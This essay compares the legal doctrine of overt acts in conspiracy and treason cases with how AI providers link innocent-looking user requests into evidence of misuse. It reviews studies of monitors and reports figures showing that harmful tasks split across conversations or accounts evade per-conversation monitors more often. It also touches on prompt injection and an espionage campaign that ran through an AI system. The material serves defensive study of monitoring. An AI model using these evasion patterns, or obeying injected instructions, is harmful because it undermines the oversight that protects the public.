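# Overt acts and AI requests: when a user's innocent-looking questions count as evidence of planned misuse

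## What an overt act is and why the law asks for one

In criminal law, an overt act is an outward act that someone does to carry out a criminal plan. The act need not be a crime in itself or look suspicious. A common example is buying a ski mask, which is lawful. But if the buyer has agreed with two friends to rob a bank and wants the mask to hide his face, the purchase is an overt act in a conspiracy, and a prosecutor can show the jury the receipt. The prosecutor still has to prove the plan, since only the plan distinguishes this purchase from an ordinary one.

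Companies that run AI models for the public face a similar problem. A user may ask a series of questions that are each harmless but together might be preparation for a crime, and someone at the company has to decide whether to count them against the user. Courts have argued for centuries about how much an innocent-looking act can count and what else a prosecutor must show before it counts at all. Their answers come mainly from conspiracy and treason cases, and the overt act matters far more in treason than in conspiracy.

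### The act in a conspiracy

A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The general US federal law against it is section 371 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States* (2022). It applies once people have conspired to commit a federal offence, or to defraud the government, and one or more of them "do any act to effect the object of the conspiracy". The planned crime need not be carried out or even attempted. The maximum prison term is five years. The Congressional Research Service's overview *Federal Conspiracy Law* gives the usual justification for intervening this early, which is that people who join together in crime are more dangerous than a lone offender.

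*Conspiracy*, the Sixth Circuit's chapter of model jury instructions for federal trials in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, lists four elements of the offence. The government must prove each beyond a reasonable doubt: (1) two or more people agreed to commit the crime; (2) the defendant knew of the conspiracy and its aims; (3) the defendant joined it intending that at least one member would carry out the crime; and (4) to help the conspiracy along, a member did one of the overt acts listed in the indictment. One act by any member is enough for all of them, so a defendant can be guilty even if an accomplice he never met did the only overt act.

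The last element requires that someone did the act to further the conspiracy. A would-be robber who buys a ski mask because he is going skiing has not committed an overt act, even if the mask later proves useful in the robbery.

The agreement is the central element of conspiracy. In *Braverman v. United States* (1942), prosecutors charged a group of illegal distillers with seven conspiracies, one for each tax law they had planned to break, and the trial judge sentenced two of them to eight years each. The U.S. Supreme Court found one agreement and therefore one conspiracy, and sent the two men back for new sentences. Chief Justice Stone also wrote that a charge under the conspiracy statute in the case could not go to a jury without proof of an overt act, but that the act could be that of a single conspirator and "need not be itself a crime".

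Fifteen years later, in *Yates v. United States* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court took this close to its limit. Prosecutors had accused fourteen leaders of the Communist Party in California of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. They alleged eleven overt acts within the time limit and proved two. Both were public meetings where speakers praised Soviet leaders and criticised American foreign policy, and at one of them somebody also appealed for funds. The government conceded that nobody had said or done anything unlawful at either meeting. The Court held that such meetings could still serve as overt acts, because an overt act only has to show "that the conspiracy is at work", meaning that it has moved beyond the conspirators' minds but is not yet complete.

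The rest of the opinion makes that holding less alarming than it sounds by itself. The Court ordered the acquittal of five of the fourteen defendants because the evidence against them consisted of long membership or office in the party and activities that appeared wholly lawful. It allowed a new trial for the other nine because witnesses had described classes and an underground group that a jury might find were preparing members for sabotage and street fighting. So although a lawful meeting could serve as the overt act, prosecutors needed more than years of lawful meetings to prove the agreement.

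The Sixth Circuit instructions set out the same order of proof. An agreement can be tacit, and jurors can infer it from facts and circumstances. They may consider that people met, talked about common interests or behaved alike, but "without more" those things are not enough. Nor does a person become a conspirator just by doing something that happened to help one, so the shop assistant who sold the mask is not a conspirator on that basis alone. The commentary to the instructions cites a 1976 decision, *United States v. Van Hee*, for the principle that lawful acts lose their lawful character once they become parts of an unlawful scheme. That principle applies only if there was a scheme, and the acts that the scheme is supposed to explain cannot prove on their own that it existed.

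A jury may hear about the mask before it hears about the plan, but it must be satisfied that there was a plan before it can treat the mask as a step toward carrying it out.

### The act in treason

The overt act must meet a much stricter standard in treason cases. Article III of the US Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". A conviction requires either the testimony of two witnesses to the same overt act or a confession in open court.

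The leading case concerns Anthony Cramer, a German-born American whose friend and former business partner, Werner Thiel, went back to Germany in 1941. In June 1942 Thiel returned by submarine with a party of saboteurs and contacted Cramer. FBI agents watched the two meet at an inn and a cafeteria, with a second saboteur, Edward Kerling, present for part of the time. The men drank and had long, earnest conversations, but the prosecution could not produce two witnesses to anything they said.

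A jury convicted Cramer, and the appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that an overt act of treason need be no more than an overt act of conspiracy. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *Cramer v. United States* (1945) and reversed the conviction. Justice Jackson wrote that the act must at least show, in its setting, that the accused actually gave the enemy aid and comfort. Drinking with saboteurs in public places did not help them, and it may even have put their mission at risk. Jackson contrasted the drinks with Cramer's taking charge of Thiel's money belt, which held about $3,600, and putting most of the cash in his own safe-deposit box. That plainly helped Thiel, but the prosecution had withdrawn the charge because it lacked sufficient proof, and the Court would not accept a suspicious state of mind as a substitute. Jackson warned that to "take the intent for the deed" would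 revive the constructive treasons of English history, in which judges had stretched the offence to cover conduct well outside it.

Cramer's lawyers had asked for a stricter rule, under which the act itself had to show a traitorous intention. The Court rejected that too. It thought this rule would require the act alone to prove the whole crime, while the government's rule would leave the act with almost no function. Jurors could use the circumstances to infer what the accused intended. Jackson wrote, "Environment illuminates the meaning of acts, as context does that of words."

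Two years later, more ordinary acts were enough. Hans Max Haupt, a naturalised citizen living in Chicago, was the father of another of the saboteurs. His son Herbert had orders to buy a car and to get back his old job at a factory that made parts for the Norden bomb sight. Haupt put him up for six days, went with him to see about the job and helped him buy a 1941 Pontiac. In *Haupt v. United States* (1947), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction and life sentence. Shelter, a car and a job each moved the mission forward, which Cramer's drinks had not done. They would have helped Herbert whether or not his father knew of the mission.

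The prosecution had to prove that Haupt intended treason as well as that he helped his son, since a father who helps his son find work is not normally a traitor. The trial judge had told the jurors to acquit if Haupt meant only to help his son "as an individual". But they had evidence that Haupt knew about the mission and had said he would kill his son before sending him to fight Germany.

Justice Murphy dissented, and his objection applies beyond treason. He argued that some acts come so naturally from family feeling, kindness or religious duty that they can never firmly prove a hostile purpose. In his view, handing a saboteur a military map would be an overt act of treason because it has no innocent motive, but giving dinner to a saboteur who is also one's son would not be, even if the parent knew all about the son's plans. Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result, took nearly the opposite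 view. He thought that letting a son in at the front door was innocent on its face, but that other evidence had shown its purpose. Murphy's rule protects innocent parents but also excuses guilty ones, as long as they stick to parental acts. Under the majority's approach, the protection depends on how good the other evidence is.

### Reasons for the requirement, and its limits

The oldest reason for requiring an overt act is the fear of punishing people for what they think. An English statute of 1351 made it treason to "compass or imagine" the king's death, wording broad enough to cover idle talk. The Popehat Report's *Overt Acts and Predicate Acts, Explained*, written by a former federal prosecutor, describes the overt act requirement as a reaction to such laws. Douglas gave a similar reason in *Haupt*, writing that the requirement makes certain that a treasonable project has moved from thought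 into action.

People also sometimes agree to things they don't intend to do, and an act is some sign that they were serious. Finally, the requirement gives a conspirator a chance to change their mind after agreeing but before anyone acts, and so escape liability. Lawyers call this a *locus poenitentiae*, a place for repentance. The Court in *Braverman* mentioned both corroboration and repentance as possible explanations and saw no need to choose between them.

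The purpose of the requirement affects which acts satisfy it. An act meant to strengthen the evidence should be revealing, but almost any act will do if the aim is to give people time to back out, since it only has to show that somebody has begun. Judge Learned Hand distinguished treason from conspiracy in roughly this way in a 1919 opinion that the Supreme Court quoted in *Cramer*. He took the requirement in treason to govern what the prosecution must plead and prove, and the one in conspiracy to allow "a season of repentance". That would explain why a trip to buy a ski mask is enough for conspiracy, while Cramer's evening with two saboteurs was not enough for treason.

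Congress has often written conspiracy statutes without an overt act requirement. In *United States v. Shabani* (1994), an alleged cocaine supplier in Anchorage argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that a drug conspiracy must include an overt act, because otherwise the law would punish mere thought. The justices unanimously disagreed. The drug statute does not mention an overt act, and Justice O'Connor reasoned that the agreement is itself the criminal act, so a person who makes one has done more than think. The Court applied the same reasoning in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), a money-laundering case about a church that had promised investors double their money. It noted that Congress had written an overt act requirement into at least 22 other conspiracy statutes, and said that judges should not add one where Congress had left it out.

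*Shabani* weakens the first reason for the rule. If agreeing to commit a crime is conduct, then punishing the agreement does not punish thought alone, even if no one has bought anything yet. The overt act is then an extra safeguard that legislators may add or omit.

Defence lawyers think the overt-act requirement is a poor safeguard even where it applies. Brotman, Cline and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Conspiracy*, a position paper for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), write that it "offers virtually no protection to defendants". The act may be trivial, lawful or even constitutionally protected, and it need not tend to bring the crime about, as long as someone did it for that purpose. The paper proposes requiring an overt act for every conspiracy offence and making the test stricter. The act would have to be "a real and substantive step" towards the crime, and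 it would have to be conduct rather than speech and not be protected by the Constitution. Justice Black had made part of this argument in his dissent in *Yates*, where he called the requirement "no mere formality" and denied that going to a lawful public meeting could satisfy it.

The NACDL speaks for one side of the courtroom, but its description of the rule hardly differs from the courts' own. The Popehat Report comes to much the same view from a former prosecutor's chair: prosecutors now use overt acts mostly to tell their story at length. Its example is the 2023 Georgia indictment of Donald Trump and eighteen others, which set out 161 acts over 52 pages, tweets among them. (Some of the 161 were alleged crimes in their own right, which added to the confusion.)

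Judging by these cases, the critics seem to be right about conspiracy. Almost anything can be an overt act, so the requirement screens out very few people, and the need to prove agreement and intent provides nearly all of an innocent person's protection. It is dangerous to borrow the idea that harmless acts can count against a person without also requiring proof of a plan.

### From the courtroom to an AI provider

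Most people use large AI models through an app or website, which sends their text to computers the provider controls, where the model produces its reply. The provider can therefore record requests and replies and link them to an account, though how long it keeps them and who may read them depend on its policies and contracts. It cannot see how someone uses a model they have downloaded and run on a private machine. There are too many requests and replies for people to read them all, so providers rely on monitors, which are automated systems that score requests, replies or a model's actions for signs of misuse. When a score is high enough, the material may go to a reviewer, a trained person at the provider who assesses it.

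Some requests that reach a reviewer are easy to judge, such as one from a user who announces a plan to poison a relative and asks for a dose. Preparatory requests are harder to judge because they would help with a crime if the user were planning one, but they also have ordinary uses.

Suppose that over three weeks one account asks a model five things:

- what the closing routine at a certain small museum is likely to be;
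- how long places like that keep their camera footage;
- how to hire a van without a credit card;
- what silver dealers ask a seller about ownership;
- how fast private guards respond to an alarm.

Almost anyone could ask any one of these questions. Someone moving house may not have a credit card, and someone who inherits a tea service may want to know what paperwork a dealer will expect. Together, the five look like the outline of a burglary, from getting in at closing time to selling the silver. But a novelist writing about a burglary would need the same details in much the same order. A security consultant advising the museum might also ask all five, including the last two, because a thief's chances of getting away and selling the goods are part of the risk the museum is paying to understand.

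These questions could be used in a conspiracy case even though they are only questions. The Popehat Report gives the example of a man who asks his priest whether scripture would allow him to kill a neighbour. The question is lawful, and the First Amendment protects it. If the neighbour is then found murdered, the question is evidence against the man and potentially an overt act in a conspiracy with his friends. Similarly, if two people had agreed to rob the museum and one of them typed the question about the van to prepare, that question could serve as the overt act, and the prosecution would not need the other four questions.

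But it would need proof of an agreement, and the five questions don't show one, or even that a second person was involved. Someone planning alone cannot commit conspiracy. The law of attempt applies instead, and it requires a substantial step, meaning conduct that goes beyond mere preparation and strongly corroborates a criminal purpose. The reviewer has only the five questions, their dates, and whatever the provider's records show about the account that sent them.

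## Deciding which requests to read together

The five museum questions suggest a burglary only when read together. A reviewer who saw only the question about hiring a van without a credit card would have no reason to look further. So before judging whether the requests show a plan, someone has to decide which of them form a request sequence, the set of requests that a reviewer reads together as coming from one person or group.

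In a conspiracy case, criminal courts group acts by the agreement behind them, which is why the Supreme Court found a single conspiracy in *Braverman*. An AI provider has to work in the opposite order, joining requests because they share an account or resemble each other before a reviewer can look for a plan. If the provider joins the wrong requests, the reviewer may find a plan that nobody had.

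A provider can assess a single message, a whole conversation, an account's history, or the combined activity of several accounts. A wider record can reveal more, but it requires the provider to keep or compare more of people's private writing.

### From one message to a whole account

A monitor that scores each message separately intrudes least on users' privacy, because it can discard the text immediately. It will catch a user who announces a plan to poison someone and asks for a dose in one message, but it will miss nearly all misuse that is evident only when several messages are read together.

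Reading the whole conversation can reveal an earlier threat or an innocent explanation, such as a novelist's outline of the chapter. It intrudes little further on the user's privacy, because the model has to process the conversation anyway to write its next reply. But a user can easily start a new conversation. If the museum questions were spread across five conversations over three weeks, a monitor that read one conversation at a time would see only an ordinary question in each.

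Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much that boundary matters. They broke two kinds of harmful task into steps and put them to nine models in three ways. On average the attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the steps came in one message, 26% when they followed each other in one conversation, and 37.4% when each step had a conversation of its own. (For two of the nine models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.)

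They then compared ways of detecting the attacks, using 336 test cases. When a detector judged each conversation separately, 96.2% of its flags were right, but it found only 44.6% of the attacks. Their own system, which joined conversations by user ID, found 75.0%, about two-thirds more. Its reported F1 score, an average of precision and recall, implies that about 95% of its flags were right. However, the harmless test cases were failed attacks and random chats from a public collection, and random chats will seldom include anyone like the museum's security consultant.

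Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. A model then reads the assistant's replies in each conversation and identifies which of those components the replies supplied. The system adds these components to a running list for the account and flags the account when the list includes a set share of the components for any one kind of attack.

The user's stated reasons don't affect the score, because anyone can make them up. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a novelist and a burglar receive the same score if they get the same answers. The score also never falls, so a curious person who keeps an account for years can only move closer to the threshold. Isak and Dressman suggest tracking intent as a separate signal, and a provider would need to, since a list of what someone has obtained is not evidence of why they want it.

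### OpenAI's safety summaries

A provider can also carry a short note from one conversation to the next without reading the rest of the account's history. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes such notes, called "safety summaries", which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. When a conversation contains signs of one of these risks that could matter later in a rare, high-risk situation, a model trained for safety reasoning writes a brief factual note. ChatGPT uses the note in a later conversation only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It might then refuse to give details, try to calm the user or suggest something safer.

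Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. The company says it keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" and does not use them for personalisation or general memory. It has not disclosed the time limit or the threshold that triggers a summary.

The company tested the changes on conversations it had designed to be difficult. In long single conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations using GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, the rate improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

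These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rates. If 52% is a relative improvement, it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. OpenAI also did not report how often ChatGPT became guarded with users who meant no harm. It found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries, but false alarms are unlikely in everyday chats.

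The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, over more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is more worrying because ChatGPT may read later requests in light of a mistaken summary, and the later conversation may not correct the mistake. For example, a user might write about a character who wants to hurt her brother, and the summary might record that the user wants to hurt a brother.

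Still, safety summaries follow the logic of the overt act better than a running list of components does. A summary records an earlier sign that someone may intend harm, which changes the meaning of a later ordinary request, while the list contains only the ordinary requests. Neither would help much in the museum case, because the summaries don't cover burglary and the list works only for attacks that experts have broken down in advance. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

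### Grouping requests across accounts

People who want to hide a task can also divide it among several accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a state-sponsored operation in which each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, eventually detected the operation because the activity was so sustained.

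An investigator can piece such an operation together slowly, after the event. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that tries to do it while the requests are still arriving. It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
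2. The system turns the text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing group of requests. If one is close enough, the request joins that group. If not, it starts a new one. Each group has a store of earlier requests, ranked by suspicion and with duplicates removed.
4. In a small share of cases, a second model reads the request beside the most suspicious entries in its group and decides whether to allow or refuse it.

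Either of two conditions can trigger the last step. The first is that the request's own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. The second is that the group has collected several moderately suspicious entries from different accounts, whose highest scores add up to more than a set limit. Most requests meet neither condition, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

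The researchers hid 50 simulated cyberattacks among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations, and compared their system with a standard monitor that used the same model but read one conversation at a time. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused at least one request.

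| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Grouping across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Grouping across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Grouping across accounts, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

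Grouping helped in both conditions, and at the looser setting it roughly halved the number of innocent people the monitor interrupted. It worked less well in the larger stream of conversations. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, where a false-positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongly interrupted conversations. On a real service, misuse is likely to be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

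The researchers also found that the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then stayed level, however long the conversation ran. This is a good reason to read requests from separate conversations together.

But the monitor groups requests because they mean similar things, and it has no separate evidence that the people behind them know each other. Thirty students working through the same security exercise would send similar requests from thirty accounts. The tests provide little evidence of how the monitor would treat these students, because Brown and colleagues used exercises from hacking contests as the forbidden activity and drew the harmless traffic from other kinds of work. They explain that they chose the exercises as a realistic stand-in, not because providers ought to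 refuse them.

A two-month exercise in which six people tried to defeat the monitor also showed that ambiguous requests stayed in a group's store for too long and raised the false-positive rate. In the museum case, one person's question about camera footage might still be on file when a stranger asks about vans. In response, the team removed duplicates and showed the second model only the most suspicious entries. This leaves fewer entries, but they may still come from people with no connection to each other.

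### Records that do not belong together

Several people may share a single account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account used to write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. Investigators found that the account belonged to a reseller passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer wrote the grant application in about an hour. Anyone who read the account as one person's history would have attributed the virus research to every customer, and might have taken another customer's shopping or coding as part of the same project.

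Linked accounts can mislead too. In the same report, Anthropic traced nine accounts to a group in Russia that was developing software for attack drones, and found that eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. The link helped identify the developers, but it was not evidence that the work in those eight accounts was for drones. Even conspiracy law, which counts one member's act against all of them, applies only to people who joined the agreement, and sharing an office or an internet connection with a conspirator does not amount to joining.

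Giving up on joining records would also be a mistake. In another of the report's cases, a buyer was obtaining goods for Russian defence customers through requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches that seemed "individually mundane". A monitor that looked at each request separately would have found little evidence of misuse.

The museum questions could easily come from a shared account. Suppose a daughter who is moving out asks about the van, her father asks what a silver dealer will want to know about an inherited tea service, and her brother asks questions for a crime story he is writing. Read together, their questions look like a plan for a burglary. A reviewer can look for signs of a shared account, such as abrupt changes of language or subject, two conversations running at once, or more messages than one person could type. None of these signs is conclusive, but a reviewer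 who finds them should stop treating the questions as one sequence until there is a better reason to join them.

Company accounts raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a business can build an app on a provider's model and send requests from thousands of customers through one account. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for such businesses, explains that OpenAI sorts requests by risk and warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high threshold. If such requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

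To avoid this, a business can attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same across all of one customer's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing the customer's username or email address. Hashing scrambles the text mathematically, so the provider can see that two requests came from the same customer without learning the customer's name.

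According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if an organisation does not use identifiers for its customers, suspicious cyber activity can lead to the whole organisation temporarily losing access. If it does use them, OpenAI may restrict only the customer concerned, after human review and warnings. But identifiers are optional and do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's different interfaces or between sessions, so a business that forgets to resend one can split a customer's history in two.

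In a complaint on a Microsoft support forum, *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) wrote that Microsoft's cloud service had blocked his company's entire access to OpenAI's models. He suggested that medical students on the platform might have triggered the block by uploading study material full of explicit medical terms. This is only his account, and Microsoft may have had another reason. If his guess was right, many students' harmless notes looked suspicious when combined under one company's name.

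### What a longer record costs

To read requests together, a provider generally has to keep some record of them. In June 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic and its business customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* announced that the company would keep all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days to support its safety work. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes the company's explanation that these models need safeguards that work "over a retained window of usage data rather than on a single request".

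Many businesses had arrangements for providers to keep none of their data, and some are legally required to keep their own customers' information confidential. By September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* was reporting that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. The month before, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

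A provider can still monitor requests it does not retain. Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers, which score traffic as it passes, still apply to customers with a zero-retention arrangement. But if a fifth question makes the first four look different, a reviewer cannot go back and reread them.

A provider can compromise by keeping only a safety summary or a list of components instead of the full text. This partly protects privacy because it leaves less for an employee to read or a thief to steal, but it can also discard the sentence that would have cleared the user. For example, if a user asks about alarm response times for a story set in 1974, the list would include "alarm response times" but not the remark about the story.

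The same thing can happen when a provider deletes different records at different times. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as violating the rules, but keeps the safety scores for up to seven. So a score suggesting that someone misused the model may remain for as long as five years after the conversation needed to check it has been deleted. Such a score should count for very little in a later judgement.

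All this favours starting with a single conversation and reading more only for a reason. A serious warning sign can justify reading more of the same account, but joining several accounts should need some evidence of a connection besides similar requests. With these limits, a careful planner who never writes anything suspicious in any single conversation will often get through, as the 44.6% detection rate in Isak and Dressman's test suggests. A provider that finds this unacceptable for the gravest harms, such as biological weapons, has a case for automated checks on longer records in those subjects, though the case is much weaker for a museum burglary.

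### How early in a sequence monitors raise a flag

After choosing which record a monitor will read, a provider also has to consider when in that record the monitor should raise a flag. Many tests don't measure timing and give a monitor credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) also tested timing in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email and web search) working for a user, and ran 17 monitor set-ups on them.

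In just over half of the transcripts, a user splits a task into several requests. The researchers took 582 harmful goals that earlier work had divided into three to thirteen smaller requests, and 583 harmless tasks of the same general shape. They made a second version of each harmful transcript with harmless requests mixed in. They also wrote 1,644 endings in which the assistant refuses.

The remaining 2,828 transcripts are about prompt injection, where somebody hides an instruction in a document or email that the agent reads, and the user is innocent. A monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation could hardly tell whether the agent had obeyed the instruction, because the suspicious words were present either way. When the researchers asked it to judge the agent's actions instead, it separated the two cases almost perfectly. Reviewers should remember that a record can contain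 words the user never wrote and may never have seen.

Pramod and colleagues defined a "harm window" to score timing. It opens when the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In their example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, announces at message 25 that it will send the email to a company's staff, and passes stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, and excludes message 14 because an unsent draft does no damage. The typical window for split-up tasks was 10 messages long.

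The researchers allowed each monitor to flag no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts. Within that limit, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful split-up tasks, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%. The monitor with the highest detection rate, 96%, read the full conversation and judged what the requests added up to, but it flagged inside the window only 17% of the time. When the researchers had it judge the assistant's current action instead, the detection rate hardly changed and the share of flags inside the window rose to 43%.

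Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. The researchers inspected 21 of them and found that they often marked preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had appeared in the transcript.

Whether these early flags are mistakes depends on what they are used for. Every harmful transcript in the test started from a harmful goal, so the early steps were preparation for harm. If two people had agreed on the scheme, a prosecutor could have used the drafted email as an overt act. The flags were also not random, since at the same settings the monitors flagged no more than 10% of the harmless transcripts. An early flag could be a good reason for a reviewer to look at a conversation, but it would be a poor reason to cut off a user automatically, because the harmful action had not yet begun and might never have happened.

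Harmless and harmful tasks can also start with almost identical steps. When the researchers mixed harmless requests into the harmful tasks, 94 of the 582 transcripts had two neighbouring requests in nearly the same words, often because both tasks opened with the same kind of background research. No monitor could tell those requests apart by reading each one alone.

The refusals also test this weakness. In some of them, the transcript matches a harmful one up to the first harmful step, where the assistant declines. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these cases. The monitor that judged the whole conversation usually gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of at least 8 out of 10. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the assistant did nothing wrong. A reviewer assessing the user might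 disagree, since a request for help with a crime is informative about the user even if the assistant refuses. But the result shows that these monitors react strongly to how harmful a conversation sounds, even when nobody has carried out the harmful step.

So the monitors were fairly good at recognising that a sequence was heading toward harm, but much worse at identifying when preparation became execution. That distinction matters greatly in the criminal law of attempt. A provider should not assume that the user began execution at the moment the monitor flagged the sequence.

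Real conversations would probably be harder than these. In the split-up tasks, a single model wrote all the assistant's messages and made up its tool results. The researchers had also told it the harmful goal, so it sometimes acted on the goal before the user asked it to. Real users wander off the subject, change their minds and explain themselves, often badly. The 10% limit is also generous. At a 2% limit, five of the six main combinations of monitor and threat tested on one model had no workable setting. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring, which raised the share of well-timed flags on split-up tasks by about 12 percentage points on average.

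AI models determined the window, with no human raters. The main rater found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 transcripts that were supposed to be harmful. A model from another company rated 40 of the transcripts under the same written instructions and chose the same starting message as the main rater in 27. Most of the differences were over whether a particular action was harmful at all.

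## Looking for evidence of a plan

Even if the reviewer has good grounds to believe that one person asked all five museum questions, the reviewer must still decide whether that person was planning a burglary. A prosecutor in a conspiracy case can prove the plan with evidence such as an accomplice's testimony or a recorded phone call, but a provider often has only the questions, which, like a ski mask, could have an innocent use.

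Reviewers who infer a plan from a user's requests count the same evidence twice if they then treat those requests as steps that confirm the plan. For example, they might conclude from questions about closing time, cameras, a van, silver dealers and guards that the user is planning a burglary. If they then treat the question about the van as a step towards the burglary, they may become more confident that the user is planning one, even though they have learned nothing new.

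Conspiracy trials can go wrong in the same way. *Conspiracy and the Fantasy Defense* (Ek, 2015) quotes law professor Steven Morrison's sarcastic summary: we know that "defendants agreed to rob a bank because they bought ski masks", and buying the masks is an overt act because they had agreed to rob the bank.

The five questions probably share a purpose, since one person is unlikely to ask all five for unrelated reasons. But the questions alone cannot show whether that purpose is burglary, writing a novel or security consulting. To tell, the reviewer needs independent evidence of purpose, meaning evidence that the user intends harm that comes from something other than the preparatory requests being interpreted.

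### The bootstrapping problem in court

American courts faced a similar problem of circular reasoning in hearsay law. Hearsay is a statement made out of court that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Judges usually exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. They make an exception for conspirators, allowing a statement that one of them made during the conspiracy, and to help it along, to be used against the others. Before the jury may rely on the statement, the judge has to decide whether there was a conspiracy and whether the speaker and the person it is used against both belonged to it, and the statement itself is often the best evidence of that.

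In *Glasser v. United States* (1942), the Supreme Court wrote that the prosecution needed proof from another source, because otherwise hearsay would "lift itself by its own bootstraps". Most federal appeals courts took this to mean that a judge must ignore the disputed statement when deciding whether a conspiracy existed.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). An FBI informant had arranged to sell a kilogram of cocaine to Angelo Lonardo, who said in a recorded call that he had a "gentleman friend" with some questions about it. The two agreed that the friend would wait in his own car in a hotel car park. Bourjaily was there at the agreed time, and Lonardo put the cocaine in Bourjaily's car. FBI agents arrested both men and found more than $20,000 in cash. Lonardo did not testify, and Bourjaily argued that the judge should have disregarded the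 recorded remarks.

The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The Federal Rules of Evidence, enacted by Congress in 1975, let a judge consider almost anything when deciding whether evidence is admissible. Chief Justice Rehnquist saw no reason for the judge to ignore the statement itself, since pieces of evidence that prove little separately can prove a good deal together. The Court did not decide whether Lonardo's remarks would have been enough alone. Justice Stevens, who joined the majority, thought they would not, because a statement could help establish its own admissibility only "together with other support". Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the Court was giving up one of the exception's few safeguards of reliability.

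A later amendment to the rules answered the open question much as Stevens had. The judge considers the statement, but it cannot by itself establish that the conspiracy existed or that the defendant took part. Some courts had already required evidence beyond the statement, including the Ninth Circuit, which asked for some "independent proof" in *U.S. v. Mungia* (1992). The judge need only find that the conspiracy is more likely than not, a lower standard than the jury's.

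A judge worries that Lonardo was lying or boasting about his friend, whereas the reviewer knows that the user sent the five questions and is unsure only why. The present rule still suits the reviewer well, because it lets the requests help to show that there is a plan, as long as other evidence does too.

*Bourjaily* is also a good example of corroboration. Lonardo implied that a particular man would come to a particular place at a particular time, which could have turned out to be false. The museum questions can't be checked against each other in that way. If the user had never asked about the van, the other four questions would be just as consistent with planning a burglary, or with writing a novel, as they are now.

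### The case of Gilberto Valle

Courts have treated this problem most fully in the case of Gilberto Valle, where there was abundant evidence of a plan. Valle, a New York police officer, spent his late evenings on Dark Fetish Network, a website for people with violent sexual fantasies. He sent other members photographs of women he knew, including his wife, and discussed kidnapping, killing and eating the women. In September 2012 his wife installed spyware on their shared laptop and found the chats. She moved out with their baby daughter and contacted the federal authorities.

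Prosecutors charged Valle with conspiring with three men, whom he knew only by their screen names, to kidnap several of the women. A jury convicted him in March 2013. The following year, in *United States v. Valle*, the trial judge, Paul Gardephe, overturned the verdict for lack of evidence. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, upheld the acquittal two to one in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015).

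An FBI agent testified that investigators had gone through thousands of messages between Valle and 24 people, and had classed his exchanges with 21 of them as fantasy and those with the other three as real. The agent said that people in the exchanges classed as real shared names, photographs and dates and said they were serious, while people in the others used the word "fantasy".

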